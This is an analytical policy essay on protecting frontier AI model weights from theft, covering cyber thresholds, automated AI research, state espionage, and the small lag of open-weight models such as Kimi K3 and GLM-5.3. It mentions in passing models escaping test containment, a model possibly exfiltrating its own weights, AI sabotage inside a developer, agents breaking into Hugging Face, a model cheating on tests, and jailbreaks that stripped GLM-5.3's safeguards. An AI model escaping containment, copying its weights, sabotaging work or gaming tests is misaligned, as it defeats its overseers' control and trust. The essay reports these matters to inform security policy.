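Publishing a fix can endanger people who haven't updated, because an attacker can compare the old and new software, work out what the flaw was, and exploit it. This used to take skilled work. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests, Mythos wrote an exploit for an already public Windows vulnerability in 31 minutes. Having more time before a model like this is stolen helps someone whose browser updates itself overnight, but it does very little for a hospital with old equipment that nobody can update, where a model stolen after two years may be almost as dangerous as one stolen on the first day.

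### What cyber thresholds require for the weights

OpenAI ties cyber ability to security directly. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for it.

| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI requires for security |
|---|---|---|
| High | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities | Security controls that meet its High standard |
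| Critical | Build working exploits for unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal | A Critical standard that it had not yet written, with development to halt until it had |

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical blog post, pointed out the missing response to Critical and asked OpenAI to say which attackers it plans to withstand, as Anthropic does. Without such a list, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's High standard would stop a criminal gang, or compare it with ASL-3 or RAND's levels.

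On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical abilities in an unreleased model called Astra. It had classed its earlier models no higher than High, the level below Critical. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold*, reports that OpenAI responded by testing its safeguards and security controls harder and tightening its internal handling of the model. On 1 September OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first Critical model, and it began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers gets the full abilities.

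OpenAI's framework had promised to halt development until a Critical standard existed. OpenAI did pause its largest planned training run in August while it strengthened its safeguards, and it was preparing a new version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Much of this work was meant to contain models, after one had reached outside systems during a test. Tighter permissions and network limits also hinder a thief, who has to move the weights out over the same network, but defences designed to contain a company's own model may not be enough to stop an intruder with a bribed employee. Outsiders can't easily judge whether Astra's weights are safer than those of earlier models.

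Anthropic, which built Mythos, has no cyber threshold. The table in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of July 2026 has four rows: known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, AI systems that might sabotage the people relying on them, and automated research. It mentions the theft of weights in the two weapons rows and the research row. One likely reason for omitting hacking is that the policy covers the most extreme harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, and most cyberattacks fall far short of these. But the omission is in some tension with Anthropic's warning in April that abilities like those of Mythos could have severe effects on economies, public safety and national security.

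The gap may not matter much yet, because Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having crossed the threshold for known weapons and so gives it at least ASL-3 protection for its knowledge of biology. But the table would require no protection for a model that was excellent at hacking and poor at biology. Anthropic also excluded targeted state operations from its 2025 standard because a state would gain little from a model that helps beginners with biology. If it applied the same reasoning to hacking, it would probably have to plan for stronger thieves, since Mythos can do the work of experts whom states would otherwise have to find and pay.

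On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order that applies to models with advanced cyber abilities, as measured by a classified benchmark. R&D World (2026) reports that his administration will decide which models it covers. Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. As R&D World describes it, the order does not address how developers guard the weights.

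A government could use the same benchmark to decide which models need strong security. Keeping the benchmark secret stops developers from training their models to do well or badly on it, but it also means that a company can't check in advance whether its model will need strong security. This makes it hard to prepare, because security takes months to build. The order also doesn't currently cover small or cheap open-weight models, which fall below the threshold.

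### Defenders without access

Critics say that withholding Mythos protects large companies and abandons everyone else. By June, Anthropic had approved about 200 organisations for access, but it estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. A small hospital or water company outside the programme has to defend itself with weaker models, and if Mythos leaks, its attackers will have better tools than it does. In June the US government used export controls to suspend access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and even approved defenders lost Mythos for at least two weeks.

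The usual reply is that most people don't need access to the model to benefit from it. Firefox users got Mozilla's 271 fixes without using Mythos themselves, and Anthropic chose partners whose software many others rely on. Public models also find many flaws. In three weeks, companies using Claude Opus 4.7 through a tool called Claude Security patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in their own code. Maintainers are also asking for fewer reports, so giving the model to thousands more people who will send them reports may not help much.

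This reply works for widely used software. It is much weaker for the hospital, whose problem may be a badly configured server or a program that only it uses, which no partner will scan for it. Some defenders have probably suffered attacks that Mythos could have helped them prevent, though nobody seems to have counted these cases.

The objection, however, applies only to withholding the model. Securing the weights takes nothing from defenders who use the model through a service. It also makes wider access less risky, because a developer with the only copy can expand access gradually and revoke it from people who misuse the model. Anthropic has been expanding access in this way. In October it opened a programme with three levels of access for security professionals, and since November its business customers have been able to scan their own code with Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security without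 joining that programme.

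## Automated AI research: whether weights must also be kept from states

Someone who steals a model to make a pathogen or break into a hospital's computers intends to do harm. Automated AI research can be dangerous without that intent. If a model can do much of the work of designing and training better models, whoever steals it can use it to build a more powerful one. A careless developer might then release a model that helps anyone make a bioweapon, or lose control of one that acts in ways nobody wanted.

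Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on its developers' choices, including how carefully they train a model, how well they can see what it is doing inside, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. If he is right, the same weights are more dangerous with some developers than with others, even if none of them intends harm.

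Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it did not currently expect to be able to let Claude design and build new frontier models safely without meaningful human oversight, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. Someone who stole Claude's weights could still try to use them this way despite the risk.

This is why theft by a state might count as proliferation even if the state never passes the model on. A state that steals a model because it has fallen behind is presumably in a hurry, which is some reason to expect carelessness but not proof of it.

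Theft also lets a rival skip the period a developer waits before using a new model for AI research. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones, and that Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days. A longer wait increases the need for good security, because a rival who took the weights on the day training ended could use the model for research two weeks before Anthropic did, or two to three months before under the wait Amodei recommends.

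### Who has enough computing power

Someone with only a few chips could do little research with a stolen research model. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude starts building its own successor as AI safety debate intensifies* (2026) reports that Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering in August 2026. Holding a model the size of Mythos in memory takes between 56 and 200 chips. If each such set of chips could serve 100 agents (an assumption that could easily be wrong by a factor of several), a thief would need 300 sets to run 30,000 agents at once.

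| | Heavily compressed model | Uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|
| Chips for one set | 56 | 200 |
| Chips for 30,000 agents | 16,800 | 60,000 |
| Yearly rent at $3 an hour per chip | $440 million | $1.6 billion |

This covers only the agents' thinking. They also have to train and test models to find out whether an idea works, which takes more chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) points out that leading AI companies spend far more on computing power than on researchers or data. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was head of the data company Scale AI when they wrote it. They cite analyses that found a correlation of over 95 per cent between the computing power behind a model and its scores on standard tests.

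A criminal gang or a terrorist group can't pay for an operation on this scale, and it would struggle to rent 60,000 chips without anyone noticing. A large state or technology company may already own them. The most worrying thief therefore depends on what the model can do. If it can help with a known pathogen, the most worrying thief is a small group that wants to kill people, but if it can do AI research, the greater worry is an organisation with big data centres.

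Limiting a rival's chips can partly make up for weak security, because a country short of chips can do less with stolen weights. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei wants the United States to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to cut off Chinese users' remote access to data centres. He also asks for better protection of weights and confidential research ideas.

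However, chips limit the thief less if the stolen model is good at finding more efficient ways to train, because the thief could then get more out of the same data centre. Nobody knows how far this could go, since AI agents would also need chips to run the experiments that find these methods.

### A doubling of the pace of progress

In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic tried to define when AI research becomes automated enough to need special protection. The threshold is either a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, probably because of automated research.

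Progress counts as dramatic only if it is twice as fast as both the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the best pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Anthropic must also find it plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so a company that doubled its pace only by hiring more people or buying more chips would not qualify. Finally, the trend has to look likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

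Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a developer normally triples both its computing power and its efficiency in using it each year, so its "effective" computing power grows 9-fold. To double the pace, it would need 81-fold growth (9 × 9) in a year. If the supply of chips still only tripled, efficiency would have to improve 27-fold (81 ÷ 3), which is normally three years' worth of gains (3 × 3 × 3). AI agents that merely doubled the researchers' output would probably fall well short.

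Anthropic narrowed the definition in July so that the threshold isn't met if progress stays steady or slows, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. The company says it wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which each model speeds up the creation of the next, and admits that this has been hard to define.

This threshold is a reasonable way to notice that research inside Anthropic is speeding up, but a poor way to decide when the weights are worth stealing, because Anthropic's pace depends on its own staff and chips. A developer two years behind would catch up the day it stole the model, and the model might then double that developer's pace even if it had not doubled Anthropic's. A rival with an equally good model would gain almost nothing from the theft. Anthropic says that earlier thresholds with lighter protections might make sense,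 which would help with this problem.

### Anthropic's announcement in November 2026

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which the company says it based this on "what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier Anthropic had judged that Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy allows Anthropic to count a doubling it expects but has not yet seen.

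Evidence up to the summer already put the acceleration close to the threshold. In its August risk report, Anthropic estimated it at less than a factor of 2. The company was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speedup in 2025, but thought its models had been important in sustaining the faster trend. Zinner reports that METR, which had access to the private version of the report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's figures. In the example above, that would mean roughly 76-fold growth in a year instead of 81-fold, a difference surely within the error of any such estimate.

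METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. METR also agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. The threshold is meant as an early warning, so a model could cross it some time before its theft would be disastrous.

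Other evidence points the same way but is a less direct measure of pace. The Los Angeles Times reports that Claude was leading 26 per cent of Anthropic's research and development on models in August, up from essentially none in February. "Leading" means Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. In about 90 per cent of the work, Claude did at least large chunks under close direction. An agent can lead a quarter of the tasks without doubling the pace if the slow steps still depend on people or chips.

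Outsiders can't properly check the November finding. Zinner notes that Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing forecasts for future models, the kind of evidence the finding rests on. Anthropic says it removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. That reason is fair and even serves nonproliferation, but readers still have to take the company's word. Companies selling shares also have legal reasons to disclose a risk early, and investors may like hearing that a company's research is accelerating. The finding is also a forecast, and Anthropic hasn't specified which models it has in mind or when it expects them.

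### Security close to SL4

At this threshold, Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer be able to make a strong case that a theft would not significantly increase anyone's likelihood of causing a catastrophe, explicitly including teams backed by "top-tier states". Anthropic thinks this would probably require security roughly in line with RAND's SL4.

The recommendation also covers malicious employees with the highest level of access, including the chief executive, whereas the standard for Claude Opus 4 excluded sophisticated insiders. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* explains that researchers often work with unreleased models that lack the public version's guardrails, and that an insider could use such a model to hand its own weights to a foreign government. A sufficiently capable model might also copy out its own weights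 without human involvement.

SL4 doesn't quite match Anthropic's goal, because it covers only the routine operations of leading cyber powers. A model that could double the pace of AI research would be among the most valuable targets in the world, so a leading state would presumably give it top priority. Anthropic says only that the requirement is "roughly" SL4 and depends on the strongest plausible attackers. But its goal, read strictly, requires SL5, which RAND thought in 2024 was out of reach.

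Anthropic does not promise to reach either level on its own. It plans "moonshot" research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers. These projects might produce unconventional defences but might also fail. It also plans to log all critical work on AI development and use AI to search the logs for threats, including suspicious behaviour by employees and models. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic's commitment at this threshold is to pursue the relevant goals in its published safety roadmap. Anthropic says these goals are not hard commitments.

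Anthropic's firmer promise is to delay development if it alone is about to cross this threshold. That promise could now matter because, after the November finding, Anthropic may well be about to cross it. But clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow is hard to get while other companies are close behind.

OpenAI's 2025 framework also has thresholds for AI research. A model counts as High if it helps every OpenAI researcher about as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, and it must then meet OpenAI's High security standard. It counts as Critical if it can fully automate the research, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. As with hacking, OpenAI had no security standard yet for Critical models. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommends security in line with SL3 for a model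 that has substantially accelerated AI progress, and SL4 for one that can fully automate a research team's work. Google DeepMind and Anthropic therefore agree on the security level for full automation, but Anthropic asks for stronger security when research has only sped up.

There is a serious objection to emphasising theft so much here. In May 2025 Anthropic wrote that the dangers at its lower research threshold came from AI systems sabotaging work inside the company, and generally didn't depend on anyone stealing the weights. Securing the weights reduces the number of organisations that could make a terrible mistake, but even perfect security would not prevent such sabotage or stop a developer from being reckless with a model it had built itself.

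### Rivals under a shared safety regime

Anthropic makes an exception that does not fit the national-lead rationale. Developers under a credible safety regime covering the whole industry "would not need to be treated as threats to each other's model weights". The purpose of keeping weights from a rival is to prevent a catastrophe, so theft by that rival adds much less danger if it has to take adequate precautions and outsiders can verify that it does.

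The answer is different under the national-lead rationale, because a stolen model would help China catch up with the United States just as much however carefully China managed it.

| Who takes a model that can automate AI research | Does the theft spread danger? | Does the country it came from lose its lead? |
|---|---|---|
| A rival state's developer, under no safety regime | Yes | Yes |
| A rival state's developer, under a credible safety regime | Much less | Yes |
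| A careless company in the same country | Yes | No |
| A terrorist group with few chips | Little through AI research, perhaps a lot through weapons | Only if the file reaches the rival state |

The two rationales support almost the same defences today, because no credible regime covers the world's frontier developers. The InfoCom report mentions the White House accord that American companies signed in 2026, but the accord is voluntary, and Amodei argues that a single company backing out of its commitments is enough to put the public at risk. Supporters of either rationale should therefore want to keep Chinese intelligence away from American weights for now.

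They would disagree about what to do next. Someone who cares only about nonproliferation should be willing to trade some of the lead for a regime that binds both countries, and want Chinese developers to have good security too. Someone who cares only about the lead has no reason to help a rival guard its models.

Amodei combines the two positions. According to InfoCom, he argues that stricter export controls would preserve the American lead and so give companies time to develop their models more carefully. The argument works only if companies use that time for safety, and it would be much weaker if a regime gave everyone the same time.

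The exception also has to cover security, because a careful rival with a badly protected server would still give thieves another place to steal the model. Anthropic seems to allow for this, since the regime it has in mind would enforce its recommendations, which include protecting the weights.

### The case against keeping out superpowers

Hendrycks and colleagues also want to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading and make nonproliferation one of the three parts of their strategy. But they would design security to stop well-resourced terrorists and employees who want to release the weights for ideological reasons. They call security that could withstand a superpower "implausible".

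Hendrycks and colleagues think that trying to close every route for espionage would weaken American AI and still fail to keep spies out. The effort would be extreme and could take years. They write that Chinese nationals make up more than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies, and that many others would struggle to get a security clearance. Forcing these people out would send their skills abroad, possibly to the rival the company feared, and the remaining staff would have to move to an isolated site.

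*Superintelligence Strategy* also argues that securing weights against states could make conflict more likely. It predicts that states will restrain each other through Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. If one country sought overwhelming dominance through AI, its rivals would spy on the project and sabotage it, first covertly and, if that failed, by attacking its power supply or even bombing its data centres. Each country would know this and so hold back. This deterrence requires projects to stay vulnerable. A country that tried to make its laboratories impenetrable might look as if it were preparing to win outright, and its rivals might attack before it finished.

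In their example of how such a conflict might escalate, stealing weights is at the same level as secretly degrading a training run. This suggests that if security made theft impossible, a frightened rival would lose one of its milder options and might turn to a harsher one.

Finally, they think the public release of a dangerous model could be a far greater threat than theft by a rival superpower, because it would give the weights to terrorists, who are much more likely than states to make a bioweapon. They would rather see the superpowers compete in making chips and drones than have either try to be the only country with capable AI.

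Hendrycks and colleagues worry less about a superpower stealing the weights than about terrorists getting them. That ranking is convincing for bioweapons but much less so for automated research, where what a thief can do depends on how many chips it has. A terrorist group could run only a few copies of the model and would be unlikely to build anything better than the leading companies already had, while a superpower could run tens of thousands of agents and so do much more with this capability.

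Hendrycks and colleagues would probably reply that deterrence deals with the superpower. They take reckless automated research seriously, and think a country that loses control of its AI endangers everyone. But rivals can sabotage a project only if they know about it, and a state with stolen weights can skip the long training run that would have revealed it. The state would still need a large data centre, and Hendrycks and colleagues think satellites can easily find undeclared ones. But satellite images can't show whether the computers inside are answering customers' questions or designing a new model. The researchers suggest inspections to find out, perhaps by AI systems that could check the work without revealing secrets, an idea they admit is speculative.

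### Brundage's narrower target

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, accepts much of this. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, he uses "security doomers" to mean people who think companies can't protect AI from sophisticated states, or can't do it without slowing research so much that it isn't worth it. He agrees that companies couldn't function if everyone needed a security clearance. He also thinks protecting most research secrets would cost too much, because a researcher can remember one and pass it on in a sentence.

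He thinks the weights are different, because the file is too large to memorise or to slip past a limit on outgoing data, and almost nobody needs direct access to it. Even a company's own researchers can sometimes retrain a model through software that doesn't expose the weights. This answers much of the argument about Chinese researchers, because if only a handful of people have direct access to the weights, a company can watch them closely and let everyone else work normally.

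Brundage imagines a data centre that no weights can leave unless several people approve. Equipment at both ends of each cable would let through only expected kinds of data, up to a daily limit, and anything unusual would trigger a review. Guards would protect the building, nobody would get near the chips without several others watching, and well-funded teams would repeatedly try to break in. He wants this only for the few models that need it. He aims to make stealing a model cost much more than building an equivalent one.

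Brundage offers two precedents. Nuclear powers have kept their weapons both ready for use and safe from thieves, at a cost of billions of dollars. Closer to AI, a few organisations hold the secret keys that underpin secure connections on the internet, and they routinely keep those keys safe while billions of people rely on them. The second comparison makes securing weights look easier than it is, because such a key is tiny and its owner can store it offline and rarely use it, while a popular model's weights must stay in the memory of thousands of chips that run all day. Chips that keep the weights encrypted while using them would narrow the difference, but he concedes that this technology can't yet handle full-sized commercial models.

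The main question is whether strong security is worth the slowdown in research, and the answer depends on the reason for having it. Suppose a country leads its rival by nine months, and a theft would wipe out the whole lead. If security slowed the country's research by 10 per cent, the rival would gain 1.2 months in a year. Counting only the effect on the lead, security would have to make a theft at least 13 percentage points less likely that year to break even (1.2 ÷ 9). If it slowed research by 50 per cent, the rival would gain six months and the figure would be 67 points, which no security team could honestly promise. Brundage gives a slowdown of that size as an example of what a company couldn't accept. He hopes governments can reduce the burden by funding research and sharing secure designs for every company to use.

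Slower research isn't a loss in the same way when the goal is nonproliferation. If progress is too fast for safety work to keep up, as Amodei believes, a modest slowdown might even help, as long as less careful developers don't take the lead. Strong security is therefore easier to justify from the public's standpoint than from that of a company or country that mainly wants to win.

Brundage's approach leaves one large gap. A state that can't steal the weights can still steal ideas and, if it has enough chips, use those ideas to train a similar model. Securing the weights then delays the state by however long that takes. The delay could still be valuable, because if research really is moving at twice the old pace, nine months contain eighteen months of ordinary progress, which a state that stole the weights would gain immediately.

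Brundage seems right that companies should try to keep weights from states, and Hendrycks and colleagues seem right that companies shouldn't count on succeeding. The strongest evidence from Hendrycks and colleagues is about protecting a whole company, including its people and ideas, and is less relevant to protecting one very large file. But nobody has yet shown that a file in constant use can be protected against a superpower's best effort to steal it. Until someone does, a developer with a model that can automate research should assume that a determined state might get it, and should weigh that risk when deciding whether to train the model at all.

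## Kimi K3 and other open-weight models: what security gains when others publish

Securing one company's weights prevents little if another company soon publishes a model with the same abilities. A criminal gang could wait a few months and download that model for free instead of stealing the first one. This is probably the best objection to the nonproliferation rationale. Someone can accept that frontier models are dangerous and that a thief could remove their safeguards, and still think that guarding the weights is a waste of money.

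The objection became harder to dismiss on 16 July 2026, when the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights. News Anyway's *China's Open-Source AI Strategy Splits Silicon Valley Over Kimi K3* (2026) reports that it came third on a test of tasks from 44 occupations, behind the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI but ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July. The licence lets people use, change and pass on the model, with some conditions for larger businesses, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

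K3 is far too big for a home computer, but a small group with some money could run it. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested the official weights, stored at about half a byte each. They take up about 1.4 terabytes and fit on three servers with eight 80-gigabyte chips each. Renting all 24 chips at an assumed $3 an hour each would cost $72 an hour.

### What K3 could do

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested K3's hacking ability a few days before Moonshot published the weights. In one test, they gave models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser and measured how far each model got towards a working exploit. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) report that K3 never ran code of its choosing on the target, which is the most serious outcome. The leading American models did so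 for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

K3 did better in the 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which AISI had also used to test Mythos. It reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the whole attack in 1 of 10 attempts, compared with 6 or 7 for the most capable models. A gang that tried K3 once on each of five networks as poorly defended as the simulated one would have a 41 per cent chance of completing the attack on at least one. With a model that succeeds 65 per cent of the time, the gang would almost certainly succeed at least once.

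The difference between those two chances is an example of marginal risk, which for a theft means what attackers could do with the stolen model beyond what they could do with K3 and similar models. The joint assessment comes close to measuring this for hacking, because UK AISI and CAISI turned off the American models' filters before testing them, and a thief would also have the models without filters. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the attacks. In July 2026, a stolen American model would therefore have helped a hacker considerably more than K3 could.

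Much less is known about whether K3 would help someone make a biological weapon. The two institutes tested only hacking. Agarwal's audit included knowledge with dangerous uses as one of seven topics, but it compared K3 with models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so it can't show how far K3 trailed the best models of July. Reflection's planning trial used K3 only as a baseline for Reflection's own model, so it provides little information about K3.

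### Reactions to the release

Much of the reaction in Washington concerned trade. Thorbecke's *Kimi panic is a Sputnik moment for 'Open' AI* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and accused Chinese companies of stealing intellectual property.

Others worried about the spread of the model itself. Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote in his newsletter, Import AI (2026), that most ideas about AI policy and safety depend on a few companies controlling access to their models, and that publishing models like K3 would completely change this. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategy, said he was surprised that China still allowed companies to publish models this good. According to Transformer, he later wrote that without a major breakthrough in safety, the national security implications of publishing frontier weights were becoming "simply too severe". Clark and Ball both work for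 companies that sell closed models. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to developers of both open and closed models, replied that a world relying on one model would be much more vulnerable.

Semafor's *View* argued that people should prepare for powerful models that anyone can run without safeguards, since a ban would be impossible to enforce. It said that K3 seemed "kind of 'meh'" after a week of use and that Chinese open-weight models didn't yet appear able to do much damage, but that later ones might.

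### How far open models trail

Researchers measure the lag between open-weight and closed models by asking how long ago the best closed model was as good as today's best open one. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses an index that combines many tests of general ability. In May 2026, it found that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of 4 months since January. The average gap in index scores was about the same as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

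AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, compares only hacking ability. On short tests of separate skills, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as closed models from 4 months earlier. In whole simulated attacks, it got only as far as a model from almost 7 months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, was 5 months behind on the short tests and did worse than GLM-5.2 in the simulated attacks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two more estimates, from October 2025 and October 2026.

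| Measured by | Ability | Open-weight models | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | The best at the time | About 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | The best since January 2026 | 4 |
| AISI, during 2025 | Hacking | Those released from January to September | 6 to 10 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Separate hacking skills | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 5 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Whole simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 |
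| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

The lag is longer for an amateur with one gaming graphics card. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models that can run on one caught up with frontier models within a year.

AISI warns that its figures can't be extended to abilities other than hacking. This matters because people often quote a lag of a few months as if it covered everything a model can do. Nobody seems to have published a comparable figure for biological weapons, and an open model could be 4 months behind at programming and 2 years behind at virology. AISI also said its results couldn't predict whether open models would match the sudden jump in hacking ability that came with Mythos Preview in April.

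### An open model catches up with Mythos Preview

On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. The company said the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai then published the weights.

*Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that when Anthropic ran the Chrome test, GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. So less than five months after Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview was too dangerous to release, anyone could download a model that was about as good on this test. In June, Anthropic had expected many other developers to need 6 to 12 months to get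 there. GLM-5.3 comes from only one developer, but one is enough to spread the capability if it publishes its model's weights.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has some interest in making open models look dangerous. But Z.ai also made strong claims about GLM-5.3, and *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model also succeeded at some multi-stage attacks in separate tests by Irregular. The frontier had advanced by then, though. Mythos 5, released in June, scored 78 per cent on the exploit test and GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent, according to Z.ai's own figures in CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*.

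GLM-5.3 is also much smaller than K3. It has 320 billion weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, so with some compression it fits on a single server of eight chips. Running Mythos takes at least 56 chips, if the industry estimates of its size are right. A hacker with little money might therefore get more use out of GLM-5.3 than out of a stolen Mythos.

Z.ai had added filters and trained the model to refuse malicious requests, and it planned to limit the most sensitive functions to verified users. But in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past the safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude. Someone with the weights can also remove the safeguards entirely for a few thousand dollars of computing power, according to the House Homeland Security Committee,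 which investigated Chinese models jointly with the select committee on China.

Criminals already use open models. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that someone who broke into several of South Korea's largest banks in the autumn of 2026 used an open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. The attacker might have succeeded without it. But if an open model already makes an attack possible, a stolen model doesn't give criminals a new ability to carry it out.

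### What a few months are worth

The objection can be put as a rough calculation. The harm that security prevents each year is

**p × h × L**

where *p* is the yearly chance of theft that security removes, *h* is the added harm a stolen model does in each month that no equal open model exists, and *L* is the lag, the number of months until one appears. Marginal risk comes in through *h*, which covers only harm that attackers couldn't do with the open models they already have.

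Suppose security reduces the annual chance of theft by 10 percentage points, and a stolen model would add $400 million of harm a month. Both numbers are invented, though the second is close to the harm in the earlier example, where a stolen model raised the cost of cybercrime by 1 per cent. With a lag of 4 months, security prevents $160 million of expected harm a year (0.1 × $400 million × 4). With a lag of 24 months, it prevents $960 million. The second row of the table shows the same calculation for a model that does a tenth as much harm.

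| Added harm per month (invented) | Lag of 4 months | Lag of 7 months | Lag of 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 million | $160 million | $280 million | $960 million |
| $40 million | $16 million | $28 million | $96 million |

The security staff in the earlier examples cost $26 million a year. For the more harmful model, they are worth paying for at any of these lags. For the less harmful one, they cost more than they save at a lag of 4 months and slightly less than they save at 7 months, the two ends of AISI's range for hacking.

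Security that could stop a leading state would cost far more. At an invented $500 million a year, it would pay for itself only if the lag were at least 12.5 months, even with the more harmful model. The objection therefore weakens the case for SL5 more than the case for SL3.

Once an equal open model exists, securing a closed model's weights no longer delays the spread of its capabilities, which is presumably why the EU's code of practice exempts models that open ones have surpassed. Guarding Mythos Preview from people who want it for exploits has probably achieved little since August, though it may have other abilities that GLM-5.3 lacks.

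### What the formula leaves out

The formula is right only if the thief takes the model the day it is finished. If a developer had just one model to guard, and a theft was equally likely on any day, a theft during the lag would on average leave the thief with half of it. A shorter lag would also leave fewer days on which a theft mattered. Cutting the lag from 24 months to 4 would then cut the benefit by a factor of 36 (6 × 6) instead of 6. In practice, the leading companies finish a new model every few months, so there is nearly always a recent one to steal, and the formula is closer to the truth.

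Some of the harm that the formula counts as prevented is only postponed. A gang that can't steal a model in March may carry out the same attacks in July with an open one. The value of the delay depends on how defenders use it. AISI describes the lag as time for them to prepare, which is what the companies that fixed their software with Mythos Preview were doing. But fixes don't help until they reach users. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had produced working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that were public but not yet in users' browsers.

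Open models can also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI thinks this is overstated. He points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. If he is right, four months would do very little for the hospital, even though it would help Mozilla a lot.

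In biology, a short lag may be worth even less than the formula suggests. A group that wants to make a pathogen has to set up a laboratory and learn to use it, which could easily take a year. Stealing a model 4 months before an equal one became openly available would bring the group's attack forward by 4 months at most. A lead of 24 months could cover the whole project and leave time to try again. The length of the lag therefore matters more in biology than in hacking, but nobody has established how long it is in biology.

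Another omitted point, which favours security, is that open models' lag behind the frontier can change faster than a company can build defences. The lag depends on a few companies, mostly Chinese, that could stop publishing at any time. The House Homeland Security Committee notes reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models. If that happened, the lag might go from 4 months to 24 almost immediately, while RAND's plan for SL3 takes 6 to 12 months to carry out. A developer that had neglected security because open models were close behind would then have much more valuable weights and no good way to protect them.

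### Why the real lead may be longer

The measured lags mostly compare released models, but a thief can steal a model before its release. Developers test new models privately for weeks or months, and they never sell some of them to the public. If a company typically finishes a model 2 months before releasing it (an invented figure), a public lag of 4 months means a thief could be 6 months ahead of the open models.

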